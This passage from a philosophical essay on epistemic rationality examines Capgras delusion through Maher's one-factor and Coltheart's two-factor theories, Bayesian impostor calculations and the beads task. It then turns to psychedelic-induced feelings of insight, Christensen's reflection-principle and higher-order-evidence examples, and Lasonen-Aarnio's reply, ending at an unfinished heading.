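Five of the six students responded significantly more to familiar faces than to strangers' faces, but DS did not in any session. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each session used only a few familiar faces (three in the second), and in the first session his average response to them was four times as large as his response to strangers. But three other studies of Capgras patients also found no extra response to familiar faces. The finding may extend to psychosis. *Implicit Recognition of Familiar and Unfamiliar Faces* compared three groups of 16 people and found that responses to the two kinds of face differed in healthy people and in schizophrenia patients who had no disorder of familiarity.

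### "Incorrect inference"

Most people would say that DS has reasoned badly somewhere, and the main American psychiatric manual makes bad reasoning part of its definition of delusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009), the glossaries of both DSM-IV and DSM-5 define a delusion as "a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality". The person must hold the belief firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. Beliefs that the person's culture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith, don't count.

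On this definition, someone who reached a belief without a faulty inference could not be deluded, however strange the belief. That makes the reasoning-failure account true by definition. But whether DS made a faulty inference depends on what happened in his head, and a glossary can't settle that. McKay points out in *Delusional Inference* that a valid inference from false premises may well lead to a false conclusion. Locke made the same point about the madman who thinks he is a king.

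The cognitive scientist Max Coltheart raised five objections to the definition in 2007:

- A delusion could be true, if the person has no good reason to believe it. A man with a delusion that his wife is unfaithful may happen to be right.
- Delusions might not be beliefs at all, but imaginings that people mistake for beliefs.
- It is not obvious that every delusion comes from an inference.
- Some delusions are not about external reality. Some people with schizophrenia think that they have no bodily organs, or that someone else has put thoughts into their mind.
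- A belief could be delusional even if everyone in the community held it.

The objection about inference matters most here. DSM-5's own section on schizophrenia avoids it by calling delusions "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". This definition doesn't require the belief to be false or to rest on inference, and it places the fault in how people keep the belief, so it is much closer to the broad form of the reasoning-failure account. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Unimpaired abduction to alien abduction*, is also wary of this kind of description, because if we define delusions only by how badly people treat the evidence, we may assume that deluded people think differently from everyone else before examining how other people form beliefs.

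### Maher's hypothesis

The psychologist Brendan Maher argued from the 1970s onwards that a delusion is a normal explanation of an abnormal experience. He thought patients arrive at it by a process "essentially indistinguishable from that employed by non-patients, by scientists", and by people generally.

Nie (2023) retells one of Maher's examples in *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion*. Maher shaved off his beard, and the next day a colleague remarked that something about him was different, then decided it was his tie. The colleague had a vague feeling that something had changed, looked for an explanation, and found the wrong one. Maher thought that deluded people do much the same, except that their feeling is stronger, lasts longer and should never have occurred. In support, he could cite decades of research that had found no consistent fault in the logical reasoning of people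 with schizophrenia.

It isn't clear what the abnormal experience is in Capgras delusion. The patient may vaguely sense that something about his wife is odd, or notice that he no longer feels the usual warmth. Some philosophers think the experience is richer, and that he experiences her as a woman who looks like his wife but isn't. *Strange Beliefs*, a thesis on how delusions form, proposes that he perceives her metaphorically as an impostor and then takes the experience at face value. If anything like this is right, he is in Jill's position. He believes what he seems to see, and nobody can point to a bad inference from the experience to the belief.

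Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton (2010), in *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, deny that the patient has any such conscious experience. People aren't aware of their autonomic nervous systems, so the patient can't notice that his has failed to respond. On their account, the brain unconsciously detects the failure, looks for an explanation and finds one. The first thing the patient is aware of is the belief that this woman isn't his wife. *On abductive inference and delusional belief* replies that the patient's experience is still part of the explanation.

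This dispute affects what the evidence account implies. If the patient consciously feels that his wife is a stranger, he has some evidence, though perhaps poor, that she is one. If Coltheart and colleagues are right, then from his own perspective the conviction appears with no apparent source, much as Carl's did after his operation. An internalist would then have to say that he has no evidence for it, however sensible the unconscious process that produced it.

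### The same damage without the delusion

The main objection to Maher is that some people seem to have the abnormality without the delusion. In 1995 Daniel Tranel, Hanna Damasio and Antonio Damasio reported that patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes (the lower middle part of the front of the brain) also showed no greater skin response to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. Yet these patients know who their husbands and wives are.

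Coltheart and colleagues found similar pairs for six other explanations of delusions. In Cotard delusion, people believe they are dead, perhaps because nothing around them produces any bodily response. But people with pure autonomic failure, whose autonomic systems respond to nothing, don't conclude that they have died. Some patients with a paralysed left arm insist that it belongs to somebody else, while many others with the same paralysis don't. Coltheart and colleagues conclude that a delusion needs two faults, a view called the two-factor theory. One fault produces the abnormal data and determines what the delusion is about, and the other damages the patient's ability to evaluate beliefs. Maher's is a one-factor theory, because he thinks only the experience is abnormal.

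The comparison would be more convincing if we knew that the two groups of patients had the same experience. Their skin responses are similar, but these don't reveal what seeing a face feels like. Defenders of Maher suggest that Capgras patients feel a profound strangeness, far beyond a lack of warmth. Nie answers that nobody has produced evidence of this difference, and cites a patient who apparently had the Capgras experience without the delusion. That shifts the burden of proof to Maher's defenders, though one patient is weak evidence. Nie also notes that the comparison doesn't identify the missing factor, which need not be a fault in reasoning.

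### The odds on an impostor

Coltheart and colleagues agree with Maher about the first stage of the delusion, and use Bayes' rule to show how a sensible person could reach it. Their patient considers two hypotheses about the woman in his kitchen, that she is his wife and that she is a stranger. They suppose that his prior for the stranger is 1/100. They also suppose that the missing bodily response has a probability of 999/1000 if she is a stranger and only 1/1000 if she is his wife. So:

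new odds on a stranger = 1/99 × 999 = 999/99, or about 10 to 1

The patient should now have a credence of about 0.91 that the woman who looks like his wife is a stranger. Coltheart and colleagues say that if he reaches his belief in this way, he has so far made no mistake.

McKay objects that the prior of one in a hundred is "astonishingly high". A man who meets his wife once a day, and each time gives that probability to her being an impostor, expects to meet an impostor more than three times a year. McKay repeats the calculation with a prior of 0.00027, and we can also try a smaller one, keeping the other figures the same.

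| Prior for an impostor | How often he expects one | Credence after the missing response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | Three or four times a year | 0.91 |
| 0.00027 | Once in ten years | 0.21 |
| 0.000001 | Once in about 2,700 years | 0.001 |

In round numbers, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favor of an impostor turns prior odds of 1 to 100 into odds of 10 to 1, but it turns prior odds of 1 to a million into odds of only 1 to 1,000. A patient with the lower prior should conclude that the woman is his wife and that something odd has happened to him. Coltheart and colleagues cite David Hume's argument that a witness's report of a miracle shouldn't convince us, because miracles are so improbable. McKay quotes this against them.

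For someone like DS, the missing response is probably weaker evidence than they supposed, so they probably can't answer the objection by saying it is much stronger. DS had been in a coma. If he thought there was even one chance in ten that such an injury would deaden his response to his father's face, the missing response would be at most ten times as probable if the man was a stranger as if he was his father. Even with a prior of 1/100, the odds that the man was an impostor would then be only about 1 to 10. Perhaps an unconscious process can't use what DS knows about his accident, but then it leaves out some of his most relevant evidence, and it is hard to call the result rational.

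Alternatively, patients may really have unusual priors. Parrott argues in *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities* that people with Capgras delusion think more things are possible, given what is known, than other people do. Marga Reimer makes the related point that many members of the public believe in alien visitors or the Loch Ness Monster and might not find impostors so incredible.

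There is some evidence that Capgras patients do not just have a high prior for impostors. Andrew Young asked patients what they would think if he told them that an impostor had replaced his own wife, and they often said that it would be unbelievable or absurd. Someone with a high prior for impostors should find this more plausible. Young and a colleague also asked a man with Cotard delusion which of 30 famous people were alive and which had died, and he did as well as healthy people. These patients' general views about impostors and death seem ordinary.

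If some patient did have a prior of 1/100, a subjective Bayesian would not object as long as his credences were coherent. He would also not be irrational under the narrow form of the reasoning-failure account. Under the evidence account, he would be irrational unless something in his life had given him reason to expect impostors.

### Adopting the belief and keeping it

In a 2013 review of the Bayesian accounts, the philosophers Martin Davies and Andy Egan treat why a person adopts a delusion and why it persists as separate questions. A person may have a good reason to start believing something but not to keep believing it. Even some one-factor theorists accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Philip Gerrans, who thinks it may be reasonable to come up with a delusional explanation at first but not to maintain it against the evidence.

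Coltheart and colleagues place the patient's irrationality at this later stage. Friends and family tell him that the woman is his wife. She wears a ring engraved with his wife's initials and knows things about his past that only his wife could know. In one of their examples, such evidence has a probability of 90/100 if she is his wife and 1/100 if she is a stranger. A patient who starts at 10 to 1 for the stranger should then move to about 9 to 1 for his wife. Coltheart and colleagues conjecture that the patients with ventromedial damage revise their belief in roughly this way, briefly thinking they are looking at a stranger and then changing their minds after listening to their families.

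On this account, the Capgras patient never takes in the new information. If he is 99 per cent sure that the woman is a stranger, he should expect evidence this favourable to her being his wife less than 2 per cent of the time, so he has some excuse for being surprised. But once he has seen the ring and heard his friends, he ought to take that evidence into account. Instead, patients often invent differences, for example in how the supposed stranger looks or behaves.

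McKay has three criticisms of this account, apart from the high prior. The first is that there is no evidence that patients with ventromedial damage ever take their wives for strangers, as Coltheart and colleagues admit. McKay also argues that if the missing response is strong enough to make such an implausible hypothesis credible, it should overpower the testimony of friends as well. That doesn't follow, because most of the strength of this evidence is used up in overcoming the low prior. If the prior odds are 1 to a million and the missing response favours a stranger by ten million to one, the patient ends up at 10 to 1, and his friends can talk him out of it as easily as before.

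McKay's criticism about timing is more serious. The missing response is new evidence, so a patient who had already lost the ability to revise his beliefs would have gone on believing that his wife was his wife. He must therefore lose his usual response to her, decide that she is a stranger, and only then lose the ability to change his mind, before anyone has had time to argue with him. A stroke seems unlikely to cause these changes in that order and so quickly. McKay adds that a patient who could no longer revise his beliefs should also be unable to learn that the weather had changed, and there is no sign of that.

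Coltheart and colleagues answer the point about the weather by arguing that the ability to revise beliefs is weakened but not lost. They describe a woman, AR, who believed after a stroke that her paralysed left arm was her mother's. When doctors ran ice water into her left ear, which activates the right side of the brain, she acknowledged that the arm was hers, but two hours later the delusion was back. On their view, a weakened system can still deal with passing odd thoughts, but not with evidence that recurs every time the patient sees his wife. This answer helps with the point about the weather, but less with the timing, because the patient's weakened ability to revise beliefs must still be strong enough for him to adopt the delusion.

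### A bias of two per cent

McKay, developing a suggestion by Tony Stone and Andrew Young, proposes that deluded people revise their beliefs too readily. They have a bias towards "explanatory adequacy", so they give too much weight to how well a hypothesis explains the data and too little to how plausible it was beforehand. On this account, the patient with ventromedial damage lacks the bias and finds the idea of an impostor absurd from the start, so there is no need to suppose he ever believed it. The timing problem also disappears, because the two faults can occur in either order or together.

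In McKay's model, a bias of 0.02 moves each prior 2 per cent of the way towards 1/2. With two hypotheses, the calculation for the patient who expects an impostor once in ten years is:

0.00027 + 0.02 × (0.5 − 0.00027) ≈ 0.0103

This is almost the same as the prior of 1/100 that McKay found implausible, and it leads to the same credence of 0.91 in the stranger hypothesis. A prior of one in a million would also rise to about 0.01. In effect, the bias gives every explanation, however absurd, at least one chance in a hundred. That explains why such a small bias can have such a large effect, but it also raises the question of why these patients don't have dozens of delusions. McKay could reply that little else in their lives favours an absurd explanation by a thousand to one.

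McKay deliberately leaves open how the bias works. The patient may have bad priors and combine them correctly with the evidence, or have good priors and neglect them when he weighs the evidence. On the narrow form of the reasoning-failure account, only the second patient is irrational. But both would be equally sure, on the same evidence, that their wives were strangers, and neither could tell which kind of patient he was. The evidence account treats them alike, which seems to count in its favour.

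### The beads task

Psychologists have tried to measure deluded people's reasoning directly. In 1988 S. F. Huq, Philippa Garety and David Hemsley told participants about two jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 yellow ones, and the other with the reverse. The experimenters drew up to 20 beads from one hidden jar, stopping when the participant decided which jar it was. Deluded participants asked for fewer beads than the others, and nearly half of them decided after a single bead. Psychologists call such early decisions jumping to conclusions. Some studies, such as *A replication study of JTC bias, genetic liability for psychosis*, apply the term only to decisions made after one bead.

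However, this is probably not a mistake. If both jars are equally likely at the start, one red bead justifies a credence of 0.85 that the beads come from the mostly red jar, and a second red bead raises it to about 0.97. Someone who wants to be 95 per cent sure can therefore stop after two beads of the same colour, and people who ask for many more are being very cautious. This is why some researchers say that deluded patients come closer to the Bayesian answer than healthy people do.

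That may be a little generous to the patients, since the right time to stop also depends on how much a wrong answer matters and how tedious the task is. McKay notes that experimenters typically give people no financial reason to keep going. A person who picks the red jar after one bead might be 85 per cent sure and stop out of boredom. McKay also points out that the task can't easily test whether people neglect priors. When both jars are equally likely, someone who ignores the priors gets the same answer after the first bead as someone who uses them properly. He suggests making one jar much more likely than the other from the start.

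The link with delusions does seem to be real. *Bayesian reasoning with emotional material in patients with schizophrenia* cites a meta-analysis that ties the bias specifically to delusions in psychotic disorders. In 2017 Benjamin McLean and colleagues pooled the research and linked delusions both to jumping to conclusions and to discounting evidence against one's view, though they had too little data on the second tendency to go beyond schizophrenia. Study quality is another worry. According to *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making*, only three of the 35 studies in one meta-analysis clearly reported the test conditions, and 13 gave no information about them.

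The finding also does not easily explain Capgras delusion. If the patient jumps to conclusions, he should abandon the belief just as quickly when his friends tell him he is wrong. Adding a bias against contrary evidence explains why he doesn't, but that bias should also have made him resist the idea of an impostor, which contradicted what he already believed. People without delusions also jump to conclusions about emotional subjects, and the identity of one's wife is an emotional subject.

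### Nie and the defenders of Maher

Nie's 2023 paper argues that Maher's theory can't explain why the patient settles on such a bad explanation. If he feels no warmth towards his wife, he might conclude that he has had a stroke, or that he no longer loves her. Both are more plausible than an impostor, and neither conflicts with the ring or with what his friends say. Appealing to the intensity of the experience doesn't help much, since someone rushing to a conclusion could rush to one of these.

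Ema Sullivan-Bissett and Paul Noordhof, who defend a one-factor theory, replied in 2024 that Nie had demanded too much of it. They claim only that nothing besides the experience has to be abnormal, not that everyone who has the experience will become deluded. People differ in how far they trust their own experience over the word of others, and in how suspicious they are. An explanation may also be a relief to someone who finds the experience frightening. Such differences are common and could determine who develops the delusion. In earlier work they had compared delusions to conspiracy theories, which people also hold against all the evidence without having anything clinically wrong with them.

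Nie thinks this comparison fails. Conspiracy theorists explain away contrary evidence, for instance by treating an official report as part of the plot. Deluded patients can often see that the evidence counts against their belief, but they keep believing it anyway.

Nie (2025) compares the evidence for the two theories in a rejoinder, *One-Factor versus Two-Factor Theory of Delusion*. Skin-conductance studies support the ordinary version of the abnormal experience, but nothing comparable supports the "profound" version that one-factor theorists need. Researchers have found associations between delusions and several candidates for the second fault. These associations don't prove causation, but Nie sees no evidence of even an association between delusions and the normal process of explanation that Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof propose. Nie does not endorse the two-factor theory, and suggests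 that the missing factor in some cases may be a seeming so powerful that it compels belief despite the evidence.

Nie has the stronger argument about evidence, but the two sides mostly disagree about whether the patient's thinking is abnormal, which is a separate question from whether it is irrational. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof attribute "normal range irrationality" to deluded people. If they are right, DS reasons no worse than many people with no brain injury. But he is still irrational, so the theory no longer includes Maher's claim that nothing is wrong with the patient's reasoning.

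Nie's own suggestion poses a greater problem for the reasoning-failure account. A patient who weighs the evidence correctly, sees that it counts against his belief and still can't stop believing is like Carl when he concludes that he ought to give up his belief but the implant prevents him. If a compelling seeming keeps the delusion in place, the patient's belief doesn't fit his evidence, but he may have done all the reasoning that anyone could ask of him.

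### Can deluded people respond to evidence?

The philosopher Carolina Flores argued in 2021 that deluded people have the capacity to respond properly to evidence about their delusions, but that strange experiences, strong motives and ordinary biases mask it, just as packing a glass in foam masks its fragility without making it less fragile. Some of the cases above fit this well. For two hours, AR could acknowledge that her arm was her own. Coltheart and colleagues describe Capgras patients whose delusion comes and goes, and suggest that it fades when family and doctors argue hard against it and returns when they stop. DS is a less clear example, since his father got around the delusion by agreeing with it.

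If Flores is right, these patients can count as irrational in the ordinary way on the broad form of the reasoning-failure account, because they fail to use an ability they have. If the ability is gone, it is less natural to call their failure a mistake in reasoning, just as we wouldn't call a man with no memory forgetful. On the evidence account, the belief is irrational either way, since the ring, the friends and the shared memories support the conclusion that the woman is his wife, whether or not the patient can take them in.

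The coherence account gives stranger results. Some patients' delusions have little effect on the rest of their lives. A man may say that an impostor has replaced his wife, but not worry about her or go looking for her. If he loves her, his attitudes fit together badly. A woman who decides that her husband's double is planning to harm her, and bolts the bedroom door, may be perfectly coherent, even though she is much more likely than he is to hurt someone.

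Suppose she does, and hits her husband with a lamp when he comes upstairs. Her act makes sense given what she believes, though not given her evidence. Whether she is morally to blame depends partly on her capacities, which are in dispute. If she can't respond to evidence about her husband at all, she is exempt from blame for her belief, as Carl is when his implant stops him from questioning his. If she has the capacity but it is masked, she may have only an excuse, which is stronger the harder it would have been for her to use that capacity.

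But believing that her husband is an impostor doesn't by itself give her a reason to attack him. DS thought a stranger was living in his house under his father's name, but he was friendly to the man. She also believes that her husband's double means to hurt her, and her lack of response to his face does little to explain that belief.

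## Drugs that produce certainty or impair judgement

Most drugs wear off within hours, and people usually know they have taken them, so they can reconsider whatever they became certain of once they are sober. Brain damage, by contrast, can last for years, and patients may not know that it has affected their beliefs. Drugs can also give people a reason to doubt good reasoning. Someone who has reasoned well to a correct conclusion may learn that their coffee contained a drug that severely impairs reasoning, and then have to decide whether to trust that conclusion.

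### William James and nitrous oxide

In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the American philosopher and psychologist William James wrote that mystical states seem like states of knowledge, as well as feeling, to the people who have them. He called this their noetic quality, from a Greek word for the intellect. Besides feeling bliss or fear, a person in such a state feels that they have found something out.

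James had experienced this himself after inhaling nitrous oxide (laughing gas). In 1882 he described "an intense metaphysical illumination" in which all opposites seemed to unite. He wrote or dictated sheet after sheet while intoxicated, but when he was sober they read like "meaningless drivel". One line was "What's mistake but a kind of take?" The doctor and poet Oliver Wendell Holmes had a similar disappointment with ether. Under its influence he wrote "A strong smell of turpentine prevails throughout", believing that this was the one great truth underlying all human experience.

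So a drug can apparently make someone feel they have discovered something when they haven't. James's line about mistakes hardly expresses a belief, since it is unclear what would make it true. The feeling matters more when it accompanies a claim that could be false, such as that the universe is conscious.

Researchers still measure the noetic quality. *Secular Mysticism* describes the Good Friday Experiment of 1962, in which Walter Pahnke gave twenty Protestant divinity students either psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, or a placebo. The students sat in the basement of a Boston University chapel and listened to a sermon from upstairs. The study led to a questionnaire with categories similar to James's, and clinical trials still use versions of it.

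### How a feeling of insight could mislead

In 2024 McGovern, Grimmer and colleagues published a theory of false insights under psychedelics such as psilocybin and LSD in the journal Communications Psychology. They drew on an earlier model by Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston, in which the brain constantly predicts its own input and psychedelics make it rely less on its most general assumptions. Ideas that a sober person would dismiss at once may then seem worth taking seriously. McGovern and colleagues add that psychedelics make feelings of insight more frequent and intense. People ordinarily treat such a feeling as a rough sign that an idea is right, which it often is. If a drug triggers the feeling too easily, they will have more insights, including false ones, and some of these will last as beliefs.

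The best evidence that feelings of insight can mislead comes from experiments without drugs. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) had 150 students study lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve anagrams. Some anagrams were arranged to look like a related word that was not the solution, such as one that looked like "gardener" but spelled "endanger". Students gave a wrong answer with an "aha" feeling on 37 per cent of these trials, compared with 7 to 9 per cent for the other kinds of anagram. On average, they rated the strength of the feeling at 5.8 out of 10 when they were wrong and 6.1 when they were right, so its strength could hardly have helped them tell wrong answers from right ones.

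The feeling can also spread to an unrelated claim. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), participants read claims with the last word scrambled, such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl". They had 15 seconds to unscramble it, then saw the full claim and rated its truth from 1 to 12. In the first sample of 1,500 people, the average rating was 7.21 when participants reported an aha moment and 6.35 when they didn't. A second sample of the same size gave almost the same difference. In a further experiment with 1,564 people, the effect disappeared when participants solved the anagram first and saw the claim ten seconds later. The delay may not be the only reason, because these participants also solved the anagram without seeing the rest of the claim.

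These shifts are small and around the middle of the scale, far from certainty, and nobody in either experiment had taken a drug. But they show how a person could become more confident of a claim without having any argument for it. As with Jill, it is hard to say whether the participants made an inferential error. If they unconsciously reasoned "this feels like a discovery, so it is probably true", they made one, because the discovery was about an anagram. If the feeling simply made the claim look truer, they may not have reasoned at all.

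### What people believe afterwards

Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed people who were about to take a psychedelic at a ceremony, asking how far they agreed with statements such as that mind, consciousness or soul is a fundamental quality of everything in the universe. Of the 866 people who completed the survey, only 122 were included in the comparison over time. Four weeks after the ceremony, these 122 had moved away from materialism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. The effect size was 0.33, which is fairly small, and rose to 0.46 after six months. Among the 53 who had never taken a psychedelic before, it was 0.53 and then 0.73.

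This part of the study had no control group, and its participants had chosen to go to a ceremony. How much their beliefs changed also depended on how emotionally in tune they felt with the others there and how prone they were to conform. Some may have picked up their new beliefs from the group as much as from the drug.

Timmermann and colleagues also put their questions to patients in a trial of depression treatments. Thirty patients received psilocybin therapy, and 29 took escitalopram, a standard antidepressant, for six weeks. Only the psilocybin group moved significantly away from materialism, with an effect size of 0.45. However, the difference between groups was only just significant (p = 0.041) on a one-tailed test, which counts only change in the predicted direction. It would not have met the conventional threshold of 0.05 on the more usual two-tailed test.

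The most recent placebo-controlled evidence concerns values rather than metaphysics. Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, analysed a trial in which 89 healthy volunteers took 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg of psilocybin or a placebo. The volunteers rated how much their values had changed, scoring each item from −2 to 2. Both psilocybin groups reported 0.31 to 0.39 points more overall change than the placebo group, and the difference remained after 12 weeks. They did not become more religious than the placebo group, and their personality test results did not differ. Because the volunteers judged their own change, those who realized they had taken psilocybin may have looked harder for it.

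Psilocybin can also make people less sure of a belief. Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025), in *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, gave 11 healthy people 1 mg and later 25 mg, and found that the larger dose lowered their confidence in negative beliefs about themselves. In 2024, Sandeep Nayak and colleagues reported that people who took psilocybin on their own initiative tended to attribute more of a mind to other things afterwards, but that it did not turn atheists into believers. These studies suggest that the typical change is modest, though dramatic conversions do happen. We cannot tell from any of them whether the new beliefs were reasonable.

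### Can such an experience justify a belief?

The writer Michael Pollan raised the worry in The New Yorker that psychedelic therapy might make patients feel better by giving them false but consoling beliefs, such as that a cosmic mind cares for them. Philosophers now call this the Comforting Delusion Objection, as Vintiadis (2024) explains in *Delusional beliefs and psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*. The philosopher Chris Letheby answered in *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021) that the therapy works mainly by changing how patients see themselves, and that they often gain real knowledge from it. In a symposium on the book the next year, participants disagreed about whether the psychedelic experience itself can justify a belief.

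According to Huemer's phenomenal conservatism, if it seems to someone on psilocybin that a loving mind pervades the universe, they have some justification for believing it unless they have a defeater. James similarly thought that people are entitled to treat their own mystical states as authoritative, though nobody else has a duty to accept what those states reveal.

But a person who knows about the drug probably does have a defeater. They know that psilocybin produces powerful feelings of truth and that, as Locke said of the zealots, other people have felt equally sure of incompatible things. If they would have had the feeling whether or not the universe had a mind, the feeling is no evidence that it has one.

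Letheby (2022), in *Self and Knowledge in Psychedelic Therapy*, denies that being on a drug automatically defeats the justification for a belief. He thinks that beliefs about oneself are more secure than beliefs about the cosmos. Introspection ordinarily gives people some justification for beliefs about themselves, and psilocybin may make people more introspective. If a woman notices during a session that she resents her brother, and afterwards remembers a dozen occasions when she was short with him, it is hard to see why the drug should undermine her justification for believing that she resents him.

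Fink (2022), in *Psychedelics Favour Understanding Rather Than Knowledge*, takes almost the opposite view. He grants that psychedelics can help people discover things, just as a dream of a snake eating its own tail reportedly led the chemist August Kekulé to the structure of benzene. But the dream didn't justify Kekulé's theory, and Fink thinks psychedelics can't justify beliefs either. He allows a few exceptions, such as knowing what the experience feels like.

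Fink argues that the standards of justification are social, so a drug that affects only an individual can't change them. Letheby replies that silent mathematical reasoning doesn't change the standards either, yet it can justify a belief by helping people to meet them. This reply seems decisive. Fink also argues that psychedelics are unlikely to make people's thinking reliable, since they increase suggestibility and often produce comforting delusions. Letheby answers that nobody knows how many of people's insights about themselves are genuine. He is right that this leaves the matter open, but it also gives anyone who has had such an insight a reason to be careful with it.

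Caporuscio (2022), in *Belief Now, True Belief Later*, questions whether insights about oneself are any more trustworthy. She imagines Maria, who comes out of a drug session believing that she deeply wants human connection, that a relative she thought selfish is really anxious, and that all moments of time are equally real. If the drug produced all three beliefs by weakening her old assumptions, Caporuscio sees no reason to trust the one about herself more than the others. However, Maria can make that belief true, which she can't do with the belief about time. If she starts calling her friends and letting people get close to her, she may become someone who wants connection. Someone who comes out of a bad trip believing that they can never be happy may make that belief true in the same way.

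Caporuscio explains how a false belief can become true, but this doesn't show that Maria was justified in holding it on the day of her session. At that point, it seems most sensible to treat the insight as a suggestion and test it when sober. Letheby's view is similar, since he thinks psychedelic experience alone rarely, if ever, sufficiently justifies interesting beliefs about oneself. The physicist Carlo Rovelli has recalled that time seemed to stop for him on LSD. This made him ask how he knew that the usual perception of time was right, which is a good question to take from a drug experience, though answering it requires physics.

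On the evidence account, then, a person may be rational to come out of a session a little more open to the idea that the universe is conscious, but almost never to come out certain of it. The narrow reasoning-failure account is more lenient, as it was with Carl. On that account, certainty is irrational only if the person argues that nothing so vivid could be false.

### LSQ and the reflection principle

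A person can also know in advance exactly what a drug will make them believe. In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people certain they can fly. He used it against the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen had proposed in 1984. According to this principle, people should defer to the credences they expect to have later:

credence now in a claim, given that one's later credence in it will be r = r

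It often makes sense to be as confident of something now as you know you will be later. If you know that tomorrow's forecast will leave you 90 per cent sure of rain on Sunday, you may as well be 90 per cent sure now. But suppose a man has swallowed LSQ and knows that in an hour he will be certain he can fly. The principle wrongly implies that he should be certain of it already. He should instead take precautions, such as asking a friend to lock the balcony door.

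Van Fraassen argued for the principle on the grounds that anyone who violates it will accept a set of bets sure to lose them money. The man who has taken LSQ seems to be in this position. Suppose he now gives himself a one-in-a-hundred chance of being able to fly. He will sell a bookie, for £1, a bet that pays £100 if he can. An hour later he is certain he can fly, so he will pay £99 for the same bet. The £100 payments cancel out, and he has lost £98 whether he can fly or not.

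Christensen answered that the same trick works on two people who merely disagree. Suppose a wife is 60 per cent sure that it will rain and her husband is 60 per cent sure that it won't. A bookie can sell each of them, for £6, a bet that pays £10 if they are right. Together they pay £12 and get back £10, whatever the weather. This loss doesn't mean that the couple have to agree about the rain, and a sober man has even less reason to agree with his drugged self.

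Van Fraassen compared stating a credence to making a promise, in that both commit a person to standing by what they said. The comparison may suit opinions people expect to reach by thinking, but not beliefs they expect a drug to cause. The usual response is to restrict the principle, so that people should defer to their later credences only if they expect to have more evidence by then and to respond to it properly. People who expect to be on a drug like LSQ don't meet the second condition.

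After an hour, the man may still remember swallowing the drug. If LSQ affects only this one belief, he can work out that his certainty is no evidence that he can fly. He would then be in Carl's position, certain of something he knows he has no grounds to believe.

### Sound reasoning under suspicion

Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) describes a drug that ruins people's ability to solve simple logic puzzles without giving them any particular belief. They feel quite normal and are extremely confident in their absurd answers. The drug affects 80 per cent of those who take it, and those affected almost always get the answer wrong. A volunteer for an experiment with the drug drinks some coffee and tries a practice question. Given that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, he correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that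 the drug was in the coffee.

Suppose he is one of the lucky 20 per cent and reasoned perfectly. According to Christensen, he should still become much less confident. He has just received what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well he has handled his other evidence.

Adam Elga has a similar example. A pilot flying alone studies his gauges and maps and calculates that he has enough fuel to reach a more distant airfield. He then notices that he is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair people's reasoning without their noticing. His calculation was correct, but it seems that he should no longer be sure of it.

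Higher-order evidence is a strange sort of defeater. If I think a wall is red and then learn that a red light is shining on it, the way the wall looks no longer shows much about its colour. But the premises about bulls still entail the conclusion about Ferdinand after the volunteer learns about the coffee. A friend who solves the same puzzle at home and hears that the volunteer was drugged has no reason to doubt her own answer.

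Christensen's explanation is that the volunteer has to set his original reasoning aside when he judges how likely he is to be right. Without that reasoning, he knows only that four out of five people in his position get the answer wrong, so his credence in his answer should be about 0.2.

If he were allowed to rely on his reasoning, he could argue that Ferdinand is plainly not a bull, so he has solved the puzzle and the drug has probably not affected him. This is much like Roxanne checking whether her fuel gauge is accurate by reading the gauge itself. A drugged person who concluded that Ferdinand is a fierce bull could give the same argument and would find it just as convincing.

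This case raises a new problem for the reasoning-failure account, because the pilot reached his belief by good reasoning, yet it seems irrational for him to stay sure of it. A defender of the narrow form has to say that he may remain as confident as before unless he makes some further mistake in thinking about hypoxia. On the broad form, he is irrational if he ignores the warning. He is also open to criticism on the coherence account if he thinks he has probably miscalculated but stays certain of the result.

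### Lasonen-Aarnio's reply

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people in such cases can be right to keep their beliefs. In *Unreasonable Knowledge* (2010), she suggests that someone who knows something can still know it after getting misleading evidence that their method was bad. If the pilot stays sure, he may still know that he has enough fuel. But on her view he is unreasonable, because nobody can ignore only the misleading warnings about their own mind, and people who ignore such warnings will usually keep mistaken beliefs.

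She is thus criticizing the pilot for displaying a bad disposition rather than for his belief, which is good. Williamson says the reverse about the demon's victim, who has good dispositions but an unjustified belief.

In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014), Lasonen-Aarnio asks what rule the pilot is following if he should lose confidence. Suppose the first rule is to believe what the figures support, and the second is to become less confident given evidence of having applied the first badly. Someone could also have misleading evidence that they had applied the second rule badly, so they would need a third, and so on. Combining all the rules into one doesn't help, since a person could have misleading evidence about whether they had followed the combined rule. She concludes that at some point it must be possible to be rational while having strong evidence that one isn't.

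She may be right about that, but it doesn't follow that people can disregard the first warning. The state of mind she allows is also odd. Sophie Horowitz argued in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2014) that a person in this state could believe a claim while thinking that their evidence probably doesn't support it. The pilot would say that he has enough fuel, but that his figures probably don't show it. He would have to conclude that he had been lucky to reach the truth by a bad calculation, which is a bizarre thing to believe when that calculation is his only reason for thinking he has enough fuel.

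Lasonen-Aarnio's distinction explains why people are torn about the case. The pilot's figures show that he has enough fuel, and a colleague on the ground who had checked them could be sure of it. But the pilot has no such check to rely on, so the more common view, that he should become less confident, seems right.

### The Napoleon pill

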